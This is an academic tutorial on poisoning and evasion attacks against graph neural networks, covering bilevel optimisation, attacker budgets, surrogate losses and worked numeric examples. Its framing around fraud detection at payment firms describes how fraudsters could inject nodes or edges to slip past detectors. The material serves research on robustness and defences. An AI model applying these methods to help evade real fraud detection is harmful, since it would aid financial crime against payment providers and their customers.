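# Poisoning and Evasion Attacks on Graph Learning: The Bilevel Optimisation Model

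## Node classification and what an attacker may change

A graph is a set of nodes and the edges that join some pairs of them. A graph neural network (GNN) is a model that predicts something about a node from the features of that node and its neighbours. Its most common task is node classification, in which a few nodes have labels and the model must predict the classes of the rest. Because the prediction depends on a node's neighbours, an attacker who can alter the graph can alter the prediction, often by adding or removing only a few edges. A poisoning attack happens before the model is trained and corrupts what it learns, while an evasion attack happens after training, when the model's parameters are fixed.

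Fraud detection gives attackers a reason to manipulate a graph. *Heterogeneous Graph Neural Networks for Malicious Account Detection* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2018) describes a detector that ran at the payment company Alipay and caught tens of thousands of malicious accounts a day. Its nodes are accounts and devices, and an edge records that an account signed up or logged in on a device. Because phones cost money, a gang runs many accounts on a few of them, which exposes accounts that look ordinary individually. On WeChat Pay, the edges are payments, so fraudsters can choose which edges to add. According to *Grad* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), they build up normal-looking transactions with honest users and commit fraud only occasionally, until their similarity to honest users reaches 83.2%, compared with 41.8% in a standard research dataset from Amazon.

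### From graph to prediction

The graph G = (A, X) consists of an adjacency matrix A and a feature matrix X. With N nodes, A is an N × N table of zeros and ones in which Aᵤᵥ = 1 if nodes u and v share an edge. Edges have no direction, so A is symmetric. Row v of X holds the D numbers that describe node v. The set V_L contains the labelled nodes, and V_U contains the unlabelled ones. The label of node v is c_v.

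Much of the attack literature aims at one model, the graph convolutional network (GCN) of Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*. In its two-layer form it computes

Z = softmax( Â · ReLU( Â X W₁ ) · W₂ ), with Âᵤᵥ = (A + I)ᵤᵥ / √(d̃ᵤ d̃ᵥ),

where I is the identity matrix and d̃ᵤ is the number of u's neighbours plus one. The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. W₁ is a matrix of learned weights that turns each node's features into a new list of numbers. Multiplication by Â replaces each node's list with a weighted sum of its own list and its neighbours' lists: adding I puts the node itself into the sum, and the square roots keep nodes with very many neighbours from swamping the rest. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, without which the two layers would collapse into one. W₂ turns the result into a score for each class, the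 outer Â mixes over neighbours a second time, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. The entry Z_{v,c} is the probability that node v belongs to class c, according to the model.

Training chooses the weights θ = (W₁, W₂) that minimise the training loss, which is the cross-entropy on the labelled nodes:

L_train(θ; G) = − Σ_{v ∈ V_L} ln Z_{v,c_v}

A labelled node adds about 0.11 to this sum if the model assigns its true class a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 if that probability is 0.1. Unlabelled nodes have no term in the sum, but their features and edges still enter the loss through Â.

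Because Â occurs twice, the prediction for a node depends on everything within two steps of it, so an edge can affect the prediction for a node it does not touch. For example, a graph might have three accounts, with an edge between 1 and 2 and none to 3. Without the ReLU, the two rounds of mixing amount to Â², and row 1 of Â² holds the weights with which each account's features enter the prediction for account 1: ½ for account 1, ½ for account 2 and 0 for account 3. Adding an edge between 2 and 3 changes these weights to 0.42, 0.34 and 0.17. Account 3 now affects the prediction for account 1, and account 2 affects it less because it has more neighbours, although account 1's own features and edges are unchanged. *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning* (Zügner and Günnemann, 2019) attributes both the strength and the weakness of these models to this mixing.

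### Transductive and inductive settings

In the transductive setting, the training and test nodes belong to a single graph. Training uses the test nodes' features and edges but not their labels. Kipf and Welling used this setting on citation networks, with 20 labelled papers per class.

In the inductive setting, the test nodes appear only after training. *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability* (2022) uses a simple version, in which the model is trained on the training nodes and the edges among them, then given the whole graph at test time. Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*, define the goal more generally as a low expected error on new nodes, averaged over the ways the training graph might grow. Deployed fraud detectors tend to operate in this setting. The Capital One model in *Spatio-Temporal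 Directed Graph Learning for Account Takeover Fraud Detection* (2025) uses a continually growing graph and was trained on eight months of customer sessions, validated on two more and tested on another five.

### Edges, features, labels and new nodes

The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2020) sorts the attacker's possible changes by what they alter. The usual change is to add or delete an edge, which flips an entry of A and its mirror image between 0 and 1. Its example is a fraudster who fakes connections with several high-credit customers to evade a credit-scoring system. An attacker may also edit node features, such as the words in a profile, or flip labels. Labels appear only in the training loss, not in the formula for Z, so a false label has no effect unless the model is trained on it afterwards.

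Finally, the attacker can inject new nodes. Choi, Kim and Whang (2024), in *Unveiling the Threat of Fraud Gangs to Graph Neural Networks*, consider this more feasible than editing existing edges, which requires privileged access. In their scenarios, a gang creates fake reviews or fake social-media accounts and connects them to the graph so that the detector classifies the gang's real fraud nodes as benign. The gang has one budget for new nodes and another for new edges.

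### The budget and the admissible set

Some limit is necessary, since an attacker who could rewrite the whole graph would trivially win. Let G′ = (A′, X′) be the altered graph. Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, allow at most Δ changes in total:

Σ_{u<v} |A′ᵤᵥ − Aᵤᵥ| + Σ_{u,i} |X′ᵤᵢ − Xᵤᵢ| ≤ Δ

The restriction u < v means each undirected edge counts once. By convention, a flipped edge counts as much toward the budget as a flipped feature. This is slightly odd, because the same experiments found that edge changes shift the prediction more. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (2026) still describes the attacker by a budget Δ on edge and feature changes.

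A budget by itself can let through graphs that look wrong. Zügner and colleagues therefore add a statistical test on degrees, a node's degree being its number of edges. In many real networks the share of nodes with degree d falls roughly as a power law, d^(−α). The test works like this:

1. Estimate α from the n nodes whose degree is at least some minimum d_min, by α ≈ 1 + n / Σ ln( dᵢ / (d_min − ½) ). Do this for the original graph, for the altered graph, and for both lists of degrees pooled together.
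2. Compute how much better two separate power laws fit the degrees than a single common one. The result is a likelihood-ratio statistic Λ, equal to twice the difference in log-likelihood.
3. Accept the altered graph only if Λ < 0.004.

The threshold corresponds to a p-value of 0.95, whereas a statistician would normally report a difference only below 0.05. It is so strict that two independent samples from the same power law would fail 95% of the time. An altered graph can pass because it shares nearly all its degrees with the original.

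A companion rule for features lets an attacker give a node a new word only if that word already occurs elsewhere with the node's existing words, and only if the association is strong enough to pass a cut-off. Without the rule, the attack on a citation network inserted the word "david", which no paper on neural networks contained, into papers of that class. With the rule, the attack chose words like "probabilistic" and "bayesian".

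Zügner and Günnemann keep the budget and the degree test, and also forbid the attacker from removing a node's last edge. The admissible set Φ(G) contains every graph G′ that satisfies such conditions, which vary from paper to paper. The degree test probably does not restrain an attacker much, because it depends only on how many edges each node has, not where they lead. On the Citeseer citation network, Zügner and Günnemann found that enforcing it did not significantly limit the damage.

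Gosch and colleagues object instead that one budget for the whole graph is too permissive. On the citation network Cora-ML, the average node has 5.68 edges, while a budget of 5% of all edges permits 399 flips. (They print 798, which counts both matrix entries of each edge.) The attacker can use dozens of these flips on one node and replace its whole neighbourhood. When they ran an attack with only a global budget, a notable number of the nodes whose predictions it changed had received more changes than they originally had edges. A paper whose citations have all been replaced is arguably a different paper, so a changed prediction for it may not be a mistake. They therefore add a local budget for each node, usually half its degree.

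### One node or the whole graph

A targeted attack aims at one node t. If c₀ is the class of t before the attack, Zügner and colleagues let the attacker maximise

max_{c ≠ c₀} ln Z_{t,c} − ln Z_{t,c₀},

a quantity that turns positive exactly when some other class overtakes c₀. They also fix a set of attacker nodes, and every change must involve at least one of them. In a direct attack the target itself is the attacker node. In an influencer attack the target is outside the set and the attacker works through other nodes, as in the three-account example. Influencer attacks need more changes, but they fit the case of a criminal who has hijacked a few accounts and wants to affect one that he does not control. The budget in their main experiments is the target's degree plus two.

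In a global attack, the attacker wants a high misclassification rate, which is the share of evaluated nodes that the model gets wrong. It doesn't matter which nodes are misclassified or which wrong classes they receive. The budget is usually a percentage of the edges. The gang attacks studied by Choi and colleagues fall between targeted and global attacks, because the attacker has a group of fraud nodes to protect at once.

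### How large the search is

Two citation networks recur in these experiments, and Zügner and Günnemann use them in the following form. Nodes are papers and classes are topics.

| | Cora-ML | Citeseer |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes | 2,810 | 2,110 |
| Edges | 7,981 | 3,757 |
| Features per node | 2,879 | 3,703 |
| Classes | 7 | 6 |

The Cora-ML and Citeseer graphs used here are the largest connected parts of each network. Kipf and Welling use different versions of Cora and Citeseer, with 2,708 and 3,327 nodes, so their results are not directly comparable with results on these graphs. With 10% of the nodes labelled and no attack, a GCN misclassifies 16.6% of the remaining nodes on Cora-ML and 28.5% on Citeseer.

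The graphs are tiny by modern standards, but nobody can search all the possible changes to them. Cora-ML has 2,810 × 2,809 / 2 = 3,946,645 pairs of nodes, each of which the attacker may flip. There are about 8 × 10³⁰ ways to choose five of them, and for the 399 flips of a 5% budget the number of choices has 1,766 digits. The conditions in Φ(G) remove some of these choices, but far too few to make an exhaustive search feasible. Injecting nodes also leaves too many options to search. By the counting formula in *GRAPHTEXTACK* (2025), a single new node with five edges can attach to Cora-ML in about 1.5 × 10¹⁵ ways. For two such nodes that number is squared, and the choice of features multiplies the total again.

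Attacks on image classifiers avoid this problem by following the gradient, changing every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the loss. This does not work on an adjacency matrix, whose entries must be 0 or 1. One gradient step on A would put small fractions into millions of entries, and the result would not be a graph in Φ(G). In a citation graph, for example, an entry of 0.03 is meaningless because one paper either cites another or does not. Rounding the fractions back to 0 or 1 would usually just restore the original graph.

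The gradient also predicts the effect of a full flip poorly, because it describes an infinitesimal change and a flip is a change of size one. In the three-account example, let the edge between accounts 2 and 3 have a strength s that rises from 0 to 1. The weight of account 3 in the prediction for account 1 is then s / ((2 + s) √(2(1 + s))). Its slope at s = 0 is 0.35, so extrapolating from the gradient gives a weight of 0.35 at s = 1, but the true weight is 0.17. Zügner and colleagues plotted gradients against actual changes in loss for trained models and found some entries where the gradient had the wrong sign, so that a flip chosen by its gradient would hurt the attacker. *EvA* (2025) adds that flipping edges together can have a different effect from flipping them one at a time, which separate derivatives cannot show.

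Practical attacks still use gradients, but with precautions. One is to let the entries take values between 0 and 1 during the search and convert them into whole edges at the end. *Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis* (2026) uses this method for an attacker who redirects existing edges to new endpoints. The search adjusts a rewiring probability for each edge and a score for each possible new endpoint, then draws several concrete graphs from these probabilities to measure how well the attack works.

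## Poisoning written as a two-level optimisation problem

A poisoning attacker has to choose changes before the target model exists. Someone will train that model later, on the altered graph, and a change that would fool today's model may do nothing to the next one. The attacker's problem is therefore to find the graph in Φ(G) from which training produces the worst result:

max_{G′ ∈ Φ(G)} L_atk(θ*; G′)  subject to  θ* ∈ argmin_θ L_train(θ; G′)

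The part after "subject to" is ordinary training. Here argmin_θ means the parameters that minimise the training loss, so θ* is a fully trained model. L_train is still the cross-entropy on the labelled nodes, but its edges now come from G′, so θ* changes whenever the graph does. In the first part, the attack loss L_atk measures how badly the trained model performs, for example by its error on the test nodes, and the attacker searches the admissible set for the graph that makes this loss largest. This is a bilevel problem because the outer optimisation is constrained by the solution of an inner one. Zügner and Günnemann write it as minimising the negative of the attack loss, while Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, state the same problem as a maximisation.

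The problem is also a game with two moves. The attacker first picks G′, then the learner (whoever trains the model) receives G′ and picks θ. Mei and Zhu (2015) point out in *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners* that the learner does not know anyone has changed the data and runs the usual training. An attacker who knows the training procedure can therefore predict θ for any candidate graph by running the procedure on it.

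### From support vector machines to graphs

The idea is older than graph neural networks. The survey *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022) credits *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) as the pioneering work. A support vector machine (SVM) separates two classes by a boundary with as wide a margin as possible, and its hinge loss penalises points that fall on the wrong side or too close to it. The attacker adds one point with a false label to the training data and moves it to where the retrained SVM has the highest hinge loss on a separate validation set. Moving the point slightly usually changes the trained SVM smoothly, so the attacker can calculate the change from the conditions that any optimal SVM satisfies. In example runs with 100 training images of handwritten digits, a single added point raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%.

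Mei and Zhu wrote down the general form, with the learner's whole training problem as a constraint. Their attacker weighs the benefit of a corrupted model against the effort of changing the data. One of their examples is simple enough to solve by hand. The data are the number of days per year that Lake Mendota in Wisconsin was frozen, from 1900 to 2000, and a least-squares line through them has a slope of −0.1 days per year. The attacker wants to hide this warming trend by altering the counts yₜ until the slope reaches zero. Here the inner problem has an explicit solution,

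slope = Σₜ (t − 1950) yₜ / Σₜ (t − 1950)²,

and substituting it into the outer problem leaves a single level. The denominator is 85,850. If effort is the sum of the squared changes, the best attack adds 0.1 × (t − 1950) days to each year t, which takes five days away in 1900, adds five in 2000 and changes the years between by less. If effort is the sum of the absolute changes, the best attack alters a single year at one end of the record, by about 172 days. An extra 172 days of ice in one year would be hard to overlook, so the way an attacker counts changes matters a great deal.

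Few models have such a formula. For other learners, Mei and Zhu replaced the inner problem with its optimality conditions, as Biggio and colleagues had done for one point at a time. This requires a convex training loss and data that can change continuously. Mei and Zhu left discrete changes, such as flipped labels, to future work, and flipping a graph's edges is also a discrete change.

Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, extended this formulation to neural networks and to problems with more than two classes. With several classes, an attacker may want any error at all or a specific one, such as classifying 8s as 3s. In the second case, the attacker relabels the validation 8s as 3s and minimises the loss on these false labels, so L_atk is the negative of that loss. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025),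 in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, call this a min-min problem because the attacker and the learner minimise different losses. In Muñoz-González and colleagues' spam-filtering experiments, an attacker who controlled 15% of the training data raised the error of two linear classifiers to as much as 30% and that of a small neural network to as much as 25%.

Zügner and colleagues applied the formula to graph neural networks in 2018, for a single target node. Their outer objective is the targeted attack loss from the previous section, computed after retraining on the altered graph. They chose the changes against a fixed stand-in model instead of solving this problem directly, then retrained to see whether the changes still worked. Zügner and Günnemann then stated the problem for the whole graph and addressed the inner problem itself, using an approximation that differentiates through training.

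Graphs also change the structure of the problem slightly, because G′ appears in both losses. In the formula of Muñoz-González and colleagues, the validation set is clean, so the false data act only through the learned parameters. A false edge in a graph distorts training and can also distort the finished model's predictions, because it is still there when the model mixes each node's features with its neighbours'.

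### What the attacker maximises

The attacker wants to maximise the error on the unlabelled nodes, but computing that error requires their true labels, which the attacker usually doesn't have. Zügner and Günnemann propose two substitutes for this error.

One choice for the attacker's loss is the training loss itself, L_atk = L_train, because a model with a high error on its training nodes will probably do badly on other nodes too. But an overfitted model can have a low training loss and still do badly on new nodes, so an attack based only on the training loss will miss graphs that cause overfitting.

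The other substitute uses guessed labels. The attacker trains a model on the clean graph and treats its predictions for the unlabelled nodes as their true labels. The attack loss is the cross-entropy on the unlabelled nodes, computed with these guessed labels. The learner still trains only on the labelled nodes. On Cora-ML, a GCN misclassifies about one node in six even without an attack, so a similar share of the guesses is probably wrong, and for those nodes the attacker is pushing the model away from an incorrect label.

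Zügner and Günnemann compared the substitutes with an attacker who knows all the true labels. The table shows the misclassification rate (%) of a GCN after retraining on a graph with 5% of its edges changed. PolBlogs is a network of 1,222 political blogs in two classes.

| Attack loss computed on | Cora-ML | Citeseer | PolBlogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 16.6 | 28.5 | 6.4 |
| Labelled nodes | 22.0 | 30.3 | 16.3 |
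| Unlabelled nodes, guessed labels | 24.5 | 34.6 | 22.5 |
| Unlabelled nodes, true labels | 21.0 | 34.2 | 25.6 |

Attacks using guessed labels worked better than attacks using the training loss on all three graphs. More surprisingly, they also worked better than attacks using the true labels on Cora-ML, by 3.5 percentage points. This can happen because the attack only approximates the best graph for each loss, and because that loss, cross-entropy, is only a stand-in for the number of errors.

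Cross-entropy is not a very good stand-in for the number of misclassified nodes, according to Mujkanovic and colleagues, because a higher cross-entropy does not always mean a stronger attack. A node whose true class has a probability of 0.001 adds 6.9 to the sum, as much as ten nodes at 0.5. The attacker can therefore raise the loss by making the model more wrong about a node it already misclassifies, which uses up budget without adding an error. Their alternative starts from the margin by which the best wrong class leads the true one, which is what a targeted attack maximises. Applying tanh squeezes each node's margin into the range from −1 to 1, so raising the margin of a badly misclassified node adds almost nothing, and the attacker does better to target nodes near the decision boundary. For a single target node the plain margin is enough, as there are no other nodes to spend the budget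 on.

### When both sides fight over the same loss

Of these options, only L_atk = L_train makes the attacker and the learner direct opponents. The bilevel problem then simplifies to a max-min problem:

max_{G′ ∈ Φ(G)} min_θ L_train(θ; G′)

When the unlabelled nodes have guessed or true labels, the learner minimises one quantity and the attacker maximises another, and these quantities may rise together or diverge.

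A max-min attacker looks for a graph that is hard to fit. Bojchevski and Günnemann (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Node Embeddings via Graph Poisoning*, study a clean case of this. Their learner has no labels and summarises each node by a list of K numbers, chosen so that nodes close together in the graph get similar lists. Under some assumptions, the method they attack is equivalent to approximating a large matrix, derived from the graph, by a simpler one of rank K. The lowest loss the learner can reach is then

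( σ²_{K+1} + σ²_{K+2} + … )^½,

where σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … are the singular values of the matrix, which measure how much each independent pattern contributes to it. The learner keeps the K strongest patterns, and the attacker tries to put as much as possible into the rest. For an attack on one particular node, Bojchevski and Günnemann recommend a different outer loss, based on that node's list. This gives up the max-min form.

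The max-min form has a consequence that is easy to prove and somewhat unexpected. Let θ₀ be the parameters learned from the clean graph. For any altered graph G′,

min_θ L_train(θ; G′) ≤ L_train(θ₀; G′),

because θ₀ is one of the candidates on the left and the minimum cannot exceed the value at any candidate. This holds for every G′, so it also holds for the largest values:

max_{G′} min_θ L_train(θ; G′) ≤ max_{G′} L_train(θ₀; G′)

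The left side is the loss under the best poisoning attack, and the right side is the loss under the best evasion attack, which leaves the parameters at θ₀. If both sides use the same loss and the learner finds the exact minimum, retraining can only help the learner, so poisoning is never stronger than evasion. The best poisoning attack also cannot push the loss below its clean value, because the attacker can always change nothing.

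Poisoning can still beat evasion in practice, because real attacks break one or both of these assumptions. The attacker usually cares about nodes the learner does not train on. Suppose that on some altered graph the old parameters have a training loss of 0.5 and a test loss of 0.4, while another set of parameters has a training loss of 0.2 and a test loss of 0.9. The learner switches to the second set because its training loss is lower, and the test loss rises from 0.4 to 0.9. The inequality still holds for the training loss, but the attacker wants to raise the test loss.

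Training is also inexact. A GCN's training loss is not convex, and training from random starting weights for a limited number of steps may end at a higher loss than θ₀ gives on the same graph. A learner can rule this out by also evaluating θ₀ and keeping whichever parameters have the lower training loss, but this does not protect the test nodes.

Both effects could explain a result in *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2019). Xu and colleagues use the same loss for the attacker and the learner, and solve the poisoning problem approximately by alternating between updates to the graph and to the parameters. On Cora, with 5% of the edges changed, the original model misclassified 26.4% of the test nodes and the retrained model 30.8%. Retraining appears to have hurt the learner when it should have helped. However, the inequality applies to the loss,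 not the misclassification rate, and Xu and colleagues warn that their retrained weights may be suboptimal, which could by itself worsen classification. We therefore cannot tell from these two figures how much of the extra error comes from the attack.

### What changes if the learner moves first

Adversarial training reverses the order of moves. The learner chooses parameters in the knowledge that an attacker will then pick the worst graph for them:

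min_θ max_{G′ ∈ Φ(G)} L_train(θ; G′)

The two formulas can have different values, although they look nearly alike. In the following table, the attacker chooses a row, the learner chooses a column, and the entry is the loss.

| | θ = a | θ = b |
|---|---|---|
| Graph 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Graph 2 | 1 | 0 |

If the attacker moves first, the learner chooses a for graph 1 and b for graph 2. The loss is 0 either way, so the max-min value is 0. If the learner moves first, the attacker chooses graph 2 against a and graph 1 against b. The loss is always 1, so the min-max value is 1. Each player does better moving second because they can react to the other's choice.

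Xu and colleagues prove in their Proposition 2 that the difference never goes the other way. They use the opposite sign for the loss, which is why they call their poisoning method a "min-max" attack. With an attacker who maximises, their result is

max_{G′} min_θ L(θ; G′) ≤ min_θ max_{G′} L(θ; G′)

The proof takes one line. For any graph G₁ and any parameters θ₁,

min_θ L(θ; G₁) ≤ L(θ₁; G₁) ≤ max_{G′} L(θ₁; G′).

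The left end does not depend on θ₁ and the right end does not depend on G₁, so the inequality still holds when we choose G₁ to maximise the left end and θ₁ to minimise the right end. The two values are equal if the game has a saddle point, which is a pair (θ, G′) where neither player gains by changing only their own choice. Xu and colleagues note that the loss of a GNN lacks the convexity that would guarantee a saddle point.

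The evasion attack on θ₀ fits into the same ordering. Adversarial training picks the parameters with the smallest worst-case loss, so the worst-case loss for θ₀ is at least as large. If the loss function is shared and each problem is solved exactly, the loss an attacker can cause is therefore no higher for a model retrained after the attack than for an adversarially trained model, and no higher for an adversarially trained model than for θ₀.

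Adversarial training is thus a defence against evasion, and Xu and colleagues tested it as one. With up to 5% of the edges of Cora changed, it reduced the misclassification rate under attack from 28.0% to 22.0%, while the rate on the clean graph stayed at about 18%. Its guarantee does not apply to poisoning, because a learner who retrains on the altered graph replaces the parameters that the guarantee covered. The transductive setting raises separate problems for this defence.

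### When several models fit equally well

The formula has θ* ∈ argmin rather than θ* = argmin because the training loss may have several minimisers. On some altered graph, two sets of parameters might both reach the minimum training loss of 0.1 but have test errors of 10% and 40%. How useful that graph is to the attacker then depends on which set the learner finds.

Bilevel optimisation has two conventions for handling such ties. In the optimistic version, ties are resolved in favour of whoever moved first, here the attacker, so the graph counts as causing a 40% error. In the pessimistic version, they are resolved against the attacker, and the graph counts as causing a 10% error. Mei and Zhu use the optimistic version, though not the name, by letting the attacker optimise over the data and the trained model together. Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2024) do the same in *Provable Robustness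 of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* to prove that no attack within a budget can change a prediction. The optimistic version is right for a proof of safety, which has to cover the worst case for the defender, but it may overestimate how well an attack will actually work.

Some ties between minimisers don't affect the attack. In a max-min problem, the attack loss is the training loss, which is the same for all minimisers, so the optimistic and pessimistic versions agree. Swapping two hidden units of a GCN, together with their weights, changes the parameters but not the predictions. For SVMs, Gosch and colleagues solve an equivalent problem with one unknown for each labelled node. This problem can have many solutions, but they all give the same classifier.

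There may also be no minimiser. If some weights classify every labelled node correctly, scaling up the last layer's weights indefinitely drives the cross-entropy towards zero without reaching it. A penalty on large weights removes this problem. Many attacks avoid the issue by defining θ* as whatever the training procedure returns. For example, Zügner and Günnemann replace the argmin with a fixed number of gradient steps when they compute their attack.

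The random starting weights then determine which model the learner gets, and the attacker normally cannot know them. Mujkanovic and colleagues found this when attacking ProGNN, a defence that learns a corrected graph along with the model's parameters. Some of the changes they had computed against one trained model worked only if the victim trained with the same random seed. They therefore trained several models with different seeds and picked one at random at each step of the attack, which favours changes that work against most of them. This amounts to maximising an average over the possible models, so it falls between the optimistic and pessimistic versions.

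### Why exact solutions are out of reach

Bilevel problems are NP-hard even when the objectives and constraints at both levels are linear, a 1985 result by Jeroslow that Gosch and colleagues cite. No known algorithm solves every instance of an NP-hard problem in a time that grows polynomially with its size, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. A linear problem with only one level, by contrast, is easy to solve even with many thousands of variables.

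A bilevel problem can be hard even when every expression in it is linear, because the second player's response can force the first player into a yes-or-no choice. Suppose the first player picks any number x between 0 and 1, and the second player then picks the largest y that satisfies y ≤ x and y ≤ 1 − x, so y is the smaller of x and 1 − x. If the first player must make y equal to 0, the only options are x = 0 and x = 1. With many such variables, a linear bilevel problem can encode hard combinatorial problems, such as finding a subset of given numbers that adds up to a given total.

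Poisoning a GCN is further complicated because the edges are yes-or-no choices from the start and the inner problem is not convex. Even checking candidates is slow, because each one requires a training run. If a run took one second, trying every single flip on Cora-ML would take 46 days, and trying every pair of flips would take about 250,000 years. Jeroslow's result is about the worst case, though, and does not prove that any particular graph is hard to attack.

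Special structure sometimes makes the problem easier. Gosch and colleagues rewrite it for SVMs in a form that standard solvers can handle. In *Some Submodular Data-Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learners* (2015), Mei and Zhu identify a family of NP-hard poisoning problems in which the attacker's gain is submodular, meaning that each further change adds less as changes accumulate. Making the best available change at each step then comes with a theoretical guarantee. Zügner and Günnemann's attack also picks one edge at a time, but without such a guarantee, so it may miss a better set of edges. As Mujkanovic and colleagues put it, an attack gives only an upper bound on a model's robustness. If a poisoning attack raises the misclassification rate by five percentage points, the best attack within the same budget raises it by at least that much, and possibly by far more.

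## How poisoning and evasion differ

In a poisoning attack, the learner computes the victim model's parameters from the altered graph, whereas in an evasion attack, the learner has already computed them from the clean graph and they stay fixed.

Zügner and colleagues give both versions for a single target node. Their Problem 1 is the bilevel problem with the targeted attack loss, so the learner trains on the altered graph (A′, X′):

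θ* = argmin_θ L_train(θ; A′, X′)

The evasion variant, which they mention right afterwards, changes only this line:

θ* = argmin_θ L_train(θ; A, X)

The formulas differ by two primes. In both attacks, the model makes its predictions on the altered graph. With the primes, θ* depends on the attacker's choice. Without them, θ* is a constant θ₀ that the attacker can treat as given, and a single level remains:

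max_{G′ ∈ Φ(G)} L_atk(θ₀; G′)

The survey *Adversarial Attack and Defense on Graph Data* (2018) makes the same distinction. Its general formula for both attacks describes poisoning if the model trains on the altered graph and evasion if the model trains on the original.

Other sources distinguish the two attacks by timing. Jin and colleagues place poisoning before training and evasion after it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US standards agency NIST, likewise distinguishes a training stage from a deployment stage. The two criteria usually give the same classification, but Zügner and colleagues point out that timing is a poor criterion for graphs, because the test nodes are often used in training.

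Whether an attack counts as poisoning or evasion depends on the victim, not on how the attacker found the changes. The attack of Zügner and colleagues is therefore poisoning, although they chose its changes by solving an evasion problem on a fixed surrogate (stand-in) model.

### Two routes from an edge to a prediction

An edge can affect a prediction both through the features a node receives from its neighbours and through the learned parameters. If the edge changes the features that labelled nodes receive during training, the model learns different parameters, which apply to every node in the graph. An evasion attack can affect predictions only through the features nodes receive, while a poisoning attack can also affect them through the parameters.

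To evade an image classifier, an attacker must alter the image they want misclassified. Altering any other image can affect that prediction only through training, which is poisoning. In a graph, changing one node can affect the prediction for another either through training or at test time.

A graph with five nodes is small enough to work through by hand. Each node has a single number as its feature.

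| Node | Feature | Label |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.5 | +1 |
| b | −8 | −1 |
| c | 4 | none |
| u | −6.5 | none |
| t (target) | 6 | none; true class +1 |

The only edge joins b and c. For each node, the model computes h, the mean of the node's own feature and its neighbours' features, and predicts the sign of w·h. The single parameter w comes from least squares on the labelled nodes, so training minimises (w·h_a − 1)² + (w·h_b + 1)². The solution is

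w = (h_a − h_b) / (h_a² + h_b²).

On the clean graph, h_a = 0.5 and h_b = (−8 + 4)/2 = −2, which gives w = 2.5/4.25 = 0.588. The target has no neighbours, so h_t = 6 and its score is 0.588 × 6 = 3.53. The attacker may add one edge and wants to make this score negative.

| Edge added | h_a | h_b | h_t | w after retraining | Score of t, fixed model | Score of t, retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
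| none | 0.5 | −2 | 6 | 0.588 | +3.53 | +3.53 |
| b–t | 0.5 | 0.67 | −1 | −0.240 | −0.59 | +0.24 |
| a–u | −3 | −2 | 6 | −0.077 | +3.53 | −0.46 |
| t–u | 0.5 | −2 | −0.25 | 0.588 | −0.15 | −0.15 |

Adding the edge b–t makes only the fixed model misclassify t. The target now averages its own 6 with b's −8, so h_t drops to −1, and a positive w gives it a negative score. But the edge also changes b, whose mean over −8, 4 and 6 is 0.67. Node b, labelled −1, now has a higher mean than a, labelled +1. The best fit is therefore a negative w, which multiplied by the negative h_t gives t a positive score. The retrained model is right about t only by luck, since it misclassifies a and its squared error is 1.96, barely below the 2 of a model with w = 0.

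Adding the edge a–u makes only the retrained model misclassify the target. The target still has no neighbours, so its score under the fixed model does not change. But node a's value becomes the average of 0.5 and −6.5, which is −3, while b's is −2. The positive labelled node, a, now has a lower value than the negative one, b, so least squares gives a slightly negative w. The target's h is still 6, so the negative w gives it a negative score and the wrong class.

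Adding the edge t–u makes both models misclassify t. It changes h_t to −0.25 but doesn't affect h_a or h_b, because neither t nor u is a labelled node or a neighbour of one. Retraining therefore uses the same data as before and returns the same w.

The contribution of each route is easy to calculate. If w′ and h′ are the values after the attack, the target's score changes by

w′h′ − wh = w(h′ − h) + (w′ − w)h′.

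The term w(h′ − h) is the feature route, the only route available to an evasion attack. Retraining adds the term (w′ − w)h′. The two terms are −4.12 and +0.83 for b–t, 0 and −3.99 for a–u, and −3.68 and 0 for t–u. Attacks that differentiate through training use a similar split for very small changes.

The graph has ten pairs of nodes, so the attacker has ten possible flips, including the removal of b–c. Flipping b–t does the most damage to the fixed model, so it is the best evasion attack, but it fails as a poisoning attack. The most damaging flip against a retrained model is a–b, which lowers the target's score to −1.00 but has no effect on the fixed model's score. The numbers are contrived and don't show how often the best attack of one kind fails as the other on real graphs.

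### Whether the changes are still there at test time

Definitions of poisoning differ on which graph the trained model is tested on. In *Turning Strengths into Weaknesses* (2023), as in Problem 1, the attacker's edges are still present when the model makes its predictions. In *Practicable Black-box Evasion Attacks on Link Prediction in Dynamic Graphs* (2024), the attacker alters the training graph but the model is tested on clean graphs, so the attack can affect predictions only through the learned parameters.

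Both are poisoning, since the learner trains on altered data either way, but an attack using the same edge can succeed in one case and fail in the other. If b–t is present during training and removed afterwards, w is −0.24, h_t is back at 6, and the score is −1.44, so the attack succeeds. If the edge stays, the score is +0.24 and the attack fails. Removing the edge helps the attacker because the changes to w and h_t would each flip the sign of the score alone, but together they leave it unchanged. The edge t–u, by contrast, works if it stays and has no effect if it is removed before the test.

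### Label poisoning

An attacker who flips training labels leaves the features and edges alone. Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues (2024), in *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning*, write this as the same bilevel problem, except that the attacker chooses labels instead of a graph and may change at most a fixed fraction of them. This attack is purely poisoning, because it can change predictions only through the learned parameters. In the five-node graph, changing b's label to +1 leaves every h unchanged but gives w = (0.5 − 2)/4.25 = −0.353, and the target's score falls to −2.12.

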